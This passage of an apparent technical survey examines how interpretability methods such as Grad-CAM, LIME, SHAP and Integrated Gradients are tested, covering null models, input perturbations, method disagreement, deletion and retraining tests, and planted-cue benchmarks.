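The result depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. Guided Backprop got full marks on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs. Guided Backprop differs from the plain gradient only by discarding negative values at ReLUs, so on this network the two are the same. On Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps that was unrelated to the picture but raised the SSIM. Sensitivity also varied between object classes, so Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend testing each class separately.

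The paper sets no fixed threshold for passing. It concludes at one point that every method passed because all the maps changed to some degree, but elsewhere it describes Faster R-CNN as failing. Fifteen detections are too few to resolve this, and a larger sample wouldn't resolve it either without a threshold.

### Turning the comparison into a statistical test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a way to set the threshold. The tester builds many null models, which are networks known to lack the mechanism that the method claims to find, and runs the whole method on each. The tester also chooses a score for how well an explanation fits the network it came from. If $B$ is the number of null models, then

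$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at or above the observed score}}{B+1}.$$

For Grad-CAM on the pneumonia network, the score might be the correlation between each region's value on the heatmap and how much the output changes when the tester covers that region. Suppose the tester makes 99 copies of the network with random weights, and Grad-CAM scores at least as well on three of them as on the trained network. Then $p = (1+3)/(99+1) = 0.04$.

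The added 1 counts the trained network among the candidates. If training had made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, and its chance of coming in the top four would be 4%. The formula is valid for any $B$, but with a small $B$, $p$ can take only a few values. The lowest possible $p$ is $1/20 = 0.05$ with 19 null models and about 0.048 with 20.

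This version of the test also penalises random noise. A map of random noise differs from every other map, so it scores well when the tester compares maps with each other. It scores badly here because its hot regions are no more likely than other regions to matter to the output.

A low $p$ means only that the method fits the trained network better than it fits random ones. *Dead Salmons* calls this a low bar, but the test guards against a widespread problem, because researchers have also found convincing SAE features and circuits in random networks.

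### A random BERT and 300 film reviews

One part of the *Dead Salmons* demonstration, described in the previous section, used a random BERT and 300 review sentences and found chance correlations between the activations and the sentiment of the reviews. A standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 200 directions, the p-value threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00025, which these correlations are probably too weak to meet.

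In the other part, a probe trained on the random network's activations predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't remove this result, because the effect is real. Random layers scramble the information about which words a sentence contains but don't erase it, so a probe can learn that some words are more common in positive reviews. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network had computed sentiment.

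Null models expose that mistake. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, the researchers trained probes to predict sentiment from every layer of the real BERT and of 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Every layer of the real BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Most of the apparently large effect was therefore present without training BERT at all. The real BERT's advantage did grow in the later layers, so the experiment doesn't establish that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

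### Choosing the null model

Different null models keep different parts of the trained network, so each one answers a different question.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
| Word vectors kept, all later layers random | What the model learned about single words | Do the later layers add anything? |
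| One block random | Everything learned elsewhere | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Does the finding depend on individual neurons? |
| Early training checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | Did the finding appear only later in training? |
| Labels shuffled for the probe | The whole trained model | Could the probe have fitted these labels by luck? |

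*Dead Salmons* applies the null model with fixed word vectors to its pythia-160m example. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates from the raw word vectors, and about 38% after the vectors had passed through random layers. It did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, which is evidence that training added some geographical structure. Comparing the probe with random guessing would have attributed all of the geographical structure to the layers, including what was already in the word vectors.

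A poorly chosen null model can make the test worthless. An ordinary linear probe works as well on rotated activations as on the originals, so rotation can't provide evidence against a probe's finding, though it is a fair test of a claim about one neuron. Randomising a single block is a weak test in a network with skip connections, because the signal can bypass the block, as it did in ResNet-34.

The compute required is seldom a good reason to skip the comparison. Rotating activations or shuffling a probe's labels takes at most one extra run of the network per input, and even full reinitialisation needs no retraining. The shuffled-label test of Adebayo and colleagues takes more compute because it requires training a new network for each null model.

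## Repeating the explanation with small changes and rival methods

Randomising the weights checks whether an explanation changes when it should. A tester can also check whether it stays the same when it should, by changing something that makes no difference to the network and computing the explanation again. The tester can also run a second method on the same prediction and see whether the two agree. Both tests are easy to run because nobody has to know the network's true reasons. The results are harder to interpret, because a change that looks harmless may affect the network.

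### A shift that the network cancels

The cleanest version uses a change that provably leaves the computation alone. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a small network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0. It has the same weights, and only the constants added in its first layer (the biases) differ. If a first-layer neuron computes $w^\top x + b$ and the new images are $x + m$, changing the bias to $b - w^\top m$ gives

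$$w^\top(x+m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b.$$

Every neuron therefore has the same value as before, and the outputs and gradients are identical. Any difference between the two networks' maps must come from the explanation method.

The plain gradient and Guided Backprop gave identical maps under the old and new codings, but gradient times input did not. With a slope of 2, a white pixel's score falls from 2 × 1 = 2 in the old coding to 2 × 0 = 0 in the new one, and a black pixel's score falls from 2 × 0 = 0 to 2 × (−1) = −2.

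For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the reference input. The maps matched when the reference was the darkest value in the data, but not when it was zero, because zero means black in one coding and white in the other. Those two maps show the digit relative to different references, so neither is necessarily wrong. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the pattern appeared in the maps for every reference they tried. The pattern would have cancelled out if they had shifted the reference by it too. Testers should therefore record the pixel coding and the reference input with every map.

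Guided Backprop passed this test but failed the weights test on the bone X-ray. The two results are compatible because even an edge detector that does not use the network would pass this test.

### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photos that a network had classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 of 256 brightness levels. The change is hard to see, and the labels stayed the same. For the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation), the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average.

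The low overlap exaggerates how much the maps visibly change. Two sets of 1,000 pixels chosen at random from a 224-by-224 image would share only about 2%, and neighbouring pixels can swap places in the ranking without visibly changing the map. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes left the overall shape of the maps much the same.

Deliberately chosen changes had a much larger effect. In a photo of a truck, they moved the hottest part of the map to a cloud above it, while the network still answered "truck". Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate. The paper also tested influence functions, which list the training images that most affected an output. After a deliberate change of 8 levels, an average of only two of the original top five training images remained in the top five.

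In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images to produce explanation maps they had chosen in advance. They changed a photo of a dog so slightly that it looked the same, but its map became that of a cat photo. They did this with six methods, including Guided Backprop, on 100 images each. Every label stayed the same, and the median change in the network's outputs was around 0.001. Camera noise won't produce such a change, so these results matter mainly where somebody has a motive to mislead, and the results from random changes are the better guide to everyday use.

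### Why the gradient can swing while the output stays put

A network with two inputs is enough to show the effect. Suppose its output is $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which takes a single ReLU to build. At (1, 0.99), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so only the first input matters. Moving each input by 0.01, to (0.99, 1), leaves the output at 1 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), so only the second input matters.

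Dombrowski and colleagues explain the general case geometrically. All the inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface doesn't change the output, but wherever the surface bends, the perpendicular turns. In the small example, the surface is an L with its corner at (1, 1). For networks with smooth activation functions, they prove that the gradient's direction $n$ at two nearby points on the surface satisfies

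$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,q),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood and $d$ is the distance along the surface. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature has no upper limit.

To remedy this, they replace each ReLU with the softplus function, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, when computing the explanation. Softplus rounds off the ReLU's kink and is smoother for smaller $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the gradients at the two points in the example become almost the same, (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025). Smoothing also recovered the original maps of their manipulated photos. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, works similarly but typically needs 10 to 50 copies.

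However, the smoothed map explains a smoothed version of the network. In the example, it gives both inputs about equal weight, which fairly describes the area around (1, 0.99) but is false at that exact point, where raising the second input by 0.005 doesn't change the real output. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly defend the methods they tested, arguing that the gradient correctly gives the network's sensitivity at each of the two images and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile.

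### Different random seeds

LIME adds its own instability because a different random seed produces different altered copies, and therefore a different linear model, even when the network and the patient are the same. Sampled SHAP scores have the same problem. Running either method with several seeds and comparing the top features tests for this instability. Sampling noise usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

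In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the sample size until the scores stopped changing noticeably. For LIME, this took 3,000 copies on data with seven or twenty features. SHAP with seven features required no sampling because there are only $2^7 = 128$ combinations to compute.

Checking whether explanations agree across random seeds tests only for estimation error, one of the four kinds of failure described in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Even when they agree, LIME's linear model may fit the network badly, or other explanations may fit just as well.

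### When two methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues removed most of the sampling noise to measure how far the methods themselves disagree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought raw scores from different methods weren't comparable.

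Krishna and colleagues built six measures from these answers. For example, one method might explain a loan decision by salary (+), debt (−) and age (+), in that order, while another explains it by salary (+), age (−) and debt (−).

| Measure | What it compares | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that both methods list | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share listed by both in the same position | 1/3 |
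| Sign agreement | Share listed by both with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

One study compared LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on four datasets. One dataset was COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but this means little at $k = 5$, because two random choices of five features out of seven have 71% of their features in common on average. On news sentences, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

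On photos, LIME and SHAP, which scored whole segments of the picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored regions matters. It may, but the two pairs also used different methods, so these results can't separate the effect of region size from the effect of method.

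Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures how much the score changes per unit change in a feature, while the second measures how much each feature contributes to the score. Take a risk score of 0.1 × age + 1 × prior offences, for a 40-year-old with two prior offences. The gradient ranks prior offences first (1 versus 0.1), while gradient times input ranks age first (4 versus 2). Both rankings are correct, so a tester should check that two methods measure the same thing before treating a conflict as a failure.

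Practitioners seldom settled conflicts that way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a conflict, they chose SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it appeared, and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third appealed to intuition, which favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups together as 86%, which is 12 of the 14 people.

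Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their explanations are right, since the methods can share a weakness. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that people can build models for which both methods give harmless-looking explanations. Developers can also train models so that explanation methods agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes, but agreement is then no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

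### The dispute over attention

Language researchers have argued over both kinds of evidence about attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared explanation methods, including attention, and found that they often ranked words differently. The models in this debate compute a vector $h_t$ for each word and give it a weight $\alpha_t$. The weights add up to 1, and the prediction depends on the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Many papers had presented the heavily weighted words as the reason for the output.

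Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explained a model's predictions, different weights should lead to different predictions. They took a negative film review in which the model gave much of its attention to the word "waste", and constructed weights that emphasised "was" instead. The output was 0.01 with both sets of weights, which is strongly negative. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

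They also compared how attention and gradients rank the words in a text, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. The gap likely arises because each word's vector in a recurrent network also carries information about the words around it. If every word's vector $h_t$ were the same vector $h$, the attention-weighted sum would be $h$ whatever the weights were.

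In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them, so the trained model might never produce the alternative weights. A fairer rival would be a whole model trained to produce such weights. They also argued that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. If a prediction can have more than one explanation, finding a second set of weights doesn't make the first uninformative.

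This reply weakens the film-review example but doesn't affect another of Jain and Wallace's results. Without altering the model, they deleted words one at a time and measured how much the output changed. In the recurrent networks, the correlation between these changes and attention averaged between 0.05 and 0.44. Attention may therefore reflect something about how those models work, but it is a poor guide to which words the prediction depends on. The experiments don't settle the question for transformers, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites later work arguing that the answer depends heavily on the task.

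### Stable but uninformative

A program that returned the same map for every image would pass any stability test and explain nothing. An index proposed in February 2026 runs into this problem. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) as

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$, the drift, is the average distance between explanations before and after a small change. An explanation that never moves scores 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. Separate versions cover input noise, duplicated features (such as temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit), successive time steps, retrained models and shifts in the data.

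Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation gets the top score, and they call reliability necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their own results cast doubt on whether it is necessary. They checked usefulness by fitting a simple model to the features each method ranked highest. With gradient times input, that model explained 87% of the variation in the outcome, even though the method's ERI over time was only 0.21. With the constant explanation, which had an ERI of 1, the model explained none of the variation.

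The main results have other problems. MCIR, the group's own method, has zero drift everywhere by construction, not by measurement. Random scores drift less over time than Integrated Gradients, SHAP and DeepLIFT on all three datasets in the main table. On brain recordings, random scores would get an ERI of 0.996, compared with 0.977 for Integrated Gradients. One drift value for SHAP is −0.29, but drift is a distance and can't be negative. With an ordinary distance, the ERI also depends on the units of the scores. Dividing every score by 10 reduces a drift of 1 to 0.1 and raises the ERI from 0.5 to 0.91.

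The version for retrained models also assumes that models with similar outputs reason alike, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg questioned. If one training run produces a pneumonia network that relies on the metal token and the next produces one that relies on the image border, a faithful method should give different maps, and that difference would lower its score on the index.

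## Removing the parts an explanation calls important

If the pneumonia network relies on the metal token, covering the token should lower the network's score. Deletion and insertion tests apply this reasoning to a whole saliency map and produce a single number. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) describes these tests as the most popular ways to score faithfulness. They need no ground truth, but the number depends heavily on how the tester removes parts of the image.

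### The two tests

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the parts of the input (pixels, patches or words) by their scores in the map, highest first.
2. Replace the top part with its value in the reference input, run the network and record the output.
3. Replace the next part as well, record the output again, and continue until nothing of the original is left.
4. Plot the output against the number of parts replaced and take the area under the curve. A lower area is better, because a good map finds the parts whose loss makes the output fall fastest.

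In an insertion test, the tester instead starts from the reference input and restores the parts in the same order. A larger area under the curve is better.

Suppose an X-ray has four patches and a pneumonia score of 0.9, and two maps rank the patches differently.

| Patches replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, using map A's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Output, using map B's order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

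After the first replacement, the outputs average 0.25 for map A and 0.475 for map B, so map A scores better. Both end at 0.1 because the final image is the same. Researchers apply the same logic inside networks by switching off components, which they call ablation.

### Lost evidence or a damaged image?

The X-rays used to train the pneumonia network had no grey squares in them. If the network's output falls when the tester adds some, the squares may have covered evidence of pneumonia, or the output may have fallen only because the altered image is unlike the training images.

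Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photo with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photos dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the damaged photos reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

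Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs strengthening when the aim is to explain one particular network. That network's output clearly fell because somebody replaced part of the input, and a network trained on such inputs would be a different network. Their own objection is that the size of the fall depends on things nobody expects an explanation to reflect.

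Their example is a BERT model that learns to rate the sentiment of single words. To remove a word, the tester replaces it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. Every removal test therefore uses the model's output for this placeholder, which never appeared in the sentiment training. That output depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings, so two models that learned the same things about words could get different scores.

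Hase and colleagues deleted random words in five ways to test how much the method of removal matters. The models lost the least accuracy when the words were replaced with the mask token or when a setting stopped the model attending to them. On film reviews, replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token did.

Hase and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of each training text with most of its words removed. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. It also changed the explanation scores: on a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the fall in confidence after removing the most important words shrank from 55.78 to 31.62 points, with the same method choosing the words. Hase and colleagues attribute such changes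 to the unfamiliar inputs. But a model trained on incomplete texts may also have learned to predict from whatever words remain, in which case removing a few really does affect it less.

Random search chose the words in that comparison. It tries many random sets of words and keeps the one that scores best. When tested on how well the chosen words alone preserved the model's confidence, random search beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons. This result is a reason for caution about the scores as much as about LIME, because random search directly optimises the score used to evaluate it. Its wins therefore don't establish that its explanations are more faithful.

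### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The tester removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the training and test sets, trains a new network from scratch on the modified images, and measures its accuracy. If the top-ranked pixels were the informative ones, accuracy should fall sharply.

The ROAR experiments used ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each condition, with a random ranking and an edge detector for comparison. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every fraction. SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad,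 which takes their variance.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the retrained network isn't the one the map explains. According to *GANMEX* (2020), ROAR measures how well a method finds the key features of the dataset more than how well it explains a given model. Suppose the pneumonia network uses only the metal token and a map correctly marks it. If the token were removed from every X-ray, a new network could learn to recognise the hospital from the image border, and its accuracy would barely fall. ROAR would then give a correct map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing several fractions of the pixels, since accuracy should drop suddenly once all the redundant clues are gone. This would show that the clues were redundant, but not which one the original network used.

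Their own demonstration of ROAR has this problem. They made artificial data with 16 features, using the formula

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends only on the sign of $z$, and $\mathbf{a}$ is nonzero for only four features. They then tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone, which seems to vindicate ROAR. But the noise $\eta$ is in all 16 features, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones to subtract it from the other four. They are suppressor variables, like age in the blood-pressure example. The original model's accuracy fell because it was relying on them. The ranking was wrong about which features carry information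 on the label, but not about which ones the model needed.

Smooth maps also score better in tests that retrain the network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran a ROAR test on the small photos of CIFAR-10. With Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and a version of SHAP, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did much better. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method improved its result to about Grad-CAM's level.

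Song, Cha and Seo (2023) point out in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurring a finished map by a fixed rule can't add information about the network, because the rule doesn't use the network. Yet such processing often improved ROAR scores, and on three image datasets blurrier maps tended to score better, which should worry a tester. A likely reason is that scattered holes leave neighbouring pixels from which a new network can infer what is missing, while following a blurry map removes whole regions. This can't fully explain why the plain gradient scored worse than a random ranking, though, since random holes are even more scattered.

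ROAR also takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal fractions with three training runs each. This required training 120 networks, so the paper had to leave out ImageNet.

### Holes that give away the answer

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in retraining. In a task where the network must classify whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, a good map marks the object, so the tester blanks it out. The retrained network can then use the position of the hole to answer correctly, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

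They express this with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask (the set of removed pixels) and $x'$ the image after the tester has filled the holes, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side is the information about the class that a retrained network could use. The tester wants to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information about the class that the mask's shape reveals, and the third term can cancel it. If the tester fills the holes with a colour that appears nowhere else, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full.

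Rong and colleagues' method, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), fills each hole with values estimated from the surrounding pixels plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to see. They report that retraining then makes little difference to the results, so skipping it can save up to 99% of the computation. The rankings from removing the most important pixels first also agreed more closely with those from removing the least important first. However, Song and colleagues found the same link between blurriness and good scores with ROAD.

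### What counts as removed

Every version of the test must replace the removed part with something, and the choice of replacement alone can reverse a ranking. For example, the model $f = 2(1-a) + b$ outputs 3 at $a = 0$, $b = 1$. Here a low value of $a$ is evidence, as a dark patch on an X-ray can be.

| Reference value | Drop when $a$ is replaced | Drop when $b$ is replaced | More important input |
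|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | $b$ |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | $a$ |

Replacing $a$ with 0 changes nothing because $a$ is already 0. The best map in a deletion test therefore ranks $b$ first if the reference value is 0 and $a$ first if it is 0.5, although neither reference value is wrong.

Picard and colleagues show that some reference inputs favour particular methods in this way. In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ with zero lowers the output by its weight times its value, $w_i x_i$, so the best map for a deletion test ranks the features by that product. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, and occlusion (which covers one part at a time and records the drop) all do this. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the output changes by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the feature's value. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad,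 which return the weights, are then optimal. Their proof appears to contain a sign error, because positive noise on a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the best order would start with the lowest weight. Their main point still holds, because the best order depends on $w_i x_i$ when features are replaced with zero and only on $w_i$ when noise is added.

They then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a network trained on ImageNet, using 11 kinds of reference input, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the reference input. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but they don't consider that reassuring, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images that the network's activations showed to be unlike its training data. An insertion test starts from the reference input alone, so it favours whichever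 map most quickly restores something the network can recognise. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but the resulting rankings still depended on the reference input.

A good reference input should remove information without producing a strange image, but their measurements showed that the usual choices did better on one only by doing worse on the other. The network often gave a confident label even to pictures consisting only of the reference input. Software can instead fill the holes with realistic content, but this can put the evidence back. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them and the tester removes the snow, the software will probably paint in more snow. The network's output then won't fall, so a map that correctly marked the snow as important will look wrong.

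Picard and colleagues therefore compute a separate reference image for each network, adjusting it until the activations just before the final layer are near zero. When the altered inputs were equally strange, this image removed more information than the standard choices. That makes it a more reasonable default, but doesn't show that its ranking of methods is correct.

### Testing the scores themselves

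Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed tools from psychology, where researchers have long had to ask whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. They used one network trained on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector, and all 10,000 test images. Their main score was the area over the perturbation curve, the average drop in output across $L$ removal steps:

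$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps and the brackets denote an average over images. For map A in the four-patch example, it is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8)/5 = 0.52.

Removing the most important pixels first gave different winners depending on what replaced them. Gradient times input did best with the average colour, and SHAP did best with random colours. Removing the least important pixels first, where a small drop is good, reversed the ranking, putting the edge detector among the best and gradient times input last. An edge detector gives low scores to plain areas such as sky, and painting those a uniform colour takes little away from the picture. So a method that ignores the network can do well on this version of the test.

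Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether the scores ranked the methods the same way from image to image, using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the methods, since one may suit pictures of frogs and another pictures of ships. Either way, a method's average score is a poor guide to whether it gives the best map for a particular image. They stress that results from one network can't show how common such inconsistency is, and they advise testers to repeat the checks on their own network.

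Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, turned this kind of check into a general procedure called MetaQuantus. It covers scores for faithfulness as well as for other qualities, such as stability. (Scores for sparse autoencoders need checks of their own.) The tester adds noise either to the images or to the network's weights, at two strengths. Minor noise leaves the predicted label unchanged, and a good score should barely move. Disruptive noise changes the label, and a good score should get clearly worse. MetaQuantus averages four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

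- how similar the scores are before and after minor noise, taken as the average p-value of a Wilcoxon test
- how different they are after disruptive noise, taken as 1 minus that p-value
- how often the score ranks the explanation methods the same way after minor noise
- how often disruptive noise makes the score worse

With one of the two kinds of noise, Pixel-Flipping, a deletion test, scored 0.515, 1.000, 0.719 and 0.863 on ImageNet, an average of 0.774. The table shows the overall ImageNet results, averaged over both kinds.

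| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | Fall in output as top-ranked pixels go | 0.698 |
| Model Parameter Randomisation | Change in the map as weights become random | 0.697 |
| Sparseness | How concentrated the map is | 0.636 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | Stability under small changes to the image | 0.615 |
| Max-Sensitivity | Stability under small changes to the image | 0.610 |
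| Random Logit | Change in the map when explaining another class | 0.604 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Share of the map inside the object's outline | 0.580 |
| Complexity | How spread out the map is | 0.562 |
| Pointing-Game | Whether the hottest pixel is inside the outline | 0.537 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Match between pixel scores and drops in output | 0.480 |

The standard deviations run from about 0.03 to 0.10, so adjacent scores in the table are hard to tell apart. The gap between the two faithfulness scores is larger. After minor noise, Faithfulness Correlation gave a method the same rank only about a third of the time, even though it ranked just three methods. Pointing-Game's results hardly changed when noise ruined the images. Hedström and colleagues suggest this is because almost any map can score well when the object's outline is large.

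If minor noise moves a score up and down at random, the p-values will spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, which is roughly where most of the ten scores ended up. A well-behaved score would then reach about 0.875 overall, rather than 1. The requirement that scores get worse after disruptive noise is also debatable for faithfulness, because a perfect explanation method would explain a badly disrupted network as faithfully as a working one, and an ideal faithfulness score would stay high.

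Hedström and colleagues state that MetaQuantus tests reliability and not validity, so a score can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. They have tried it only on image classifiers. They recommend using several kinds of scores, and they don't think the poor results for faithfulness are a reason to stop measuring it.

### Settings to report

A deletion score means little without the choices behind it. A tester should report:

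- the size of the parts, and whether the ranking uses signed or absolute scores
- the order of removal, the fractions removed and the number of steps
- the replacement, with results for at least one other kind
- the output recorded, such as the probability of the predicted class or the accuracy over a test set
- whether the network was the original or a retrained one, and the number of training runs
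- the results of a random ranking and an edge detector on the same images
- the spread of scores across images as well as the average

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes Meta-Rank, a benchmark that ranks methods across many settings instead of one. A smaller version would be enough for the hospital that wants to test Grad-CAM on 500 X-rays. The hospital could cover the hottest region once with the average grey and once with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, and require Grad-CAM to beat the brightest-patch rule on at least 300 images both times.

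## Planting a known answer for feature attribution

When a map scores badly in a removal test, the tester can't be sure whether the map is wrong or the altered image confused the network. The tester can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what the network will rely on. The tester alters the training data so that only one cue predicts the label, trains a network, confirms that it relies on the cue, and then checks how much of the map falls on the cue.

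### Making the network depend on the cue

Adding a metal token to every pneumonia X-ray would not be enough, because the network could ignore the token and look at the lungs. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, rule this out by first weakening every other clue. With two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A network that ignores the added cue then has an expected accuracy of at most

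$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.5$, the labels are coin tosses, so the original images carry no information about them. The tester then adds the token to the images whose new label is positive. A network that gets 95% of 200 test images right must be using the token, since the chance of guessing that many correctly is less than one in $10^{40}$.

The network can also use the token's absence. It might call an X-ray negative because the usual corner is empty, so that corner belongs to the correct answer for negative images too. If $R$ is the region covering every place where the tester might have changed the image, the map's score is

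$$\text{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}.$$

A faithful map should score close to 1, while a random map scores roughly the fraction of the image that $R$ covers. The measure doesn't penalise a map for marking only part of $R$, which is fair because the network may use only that part.

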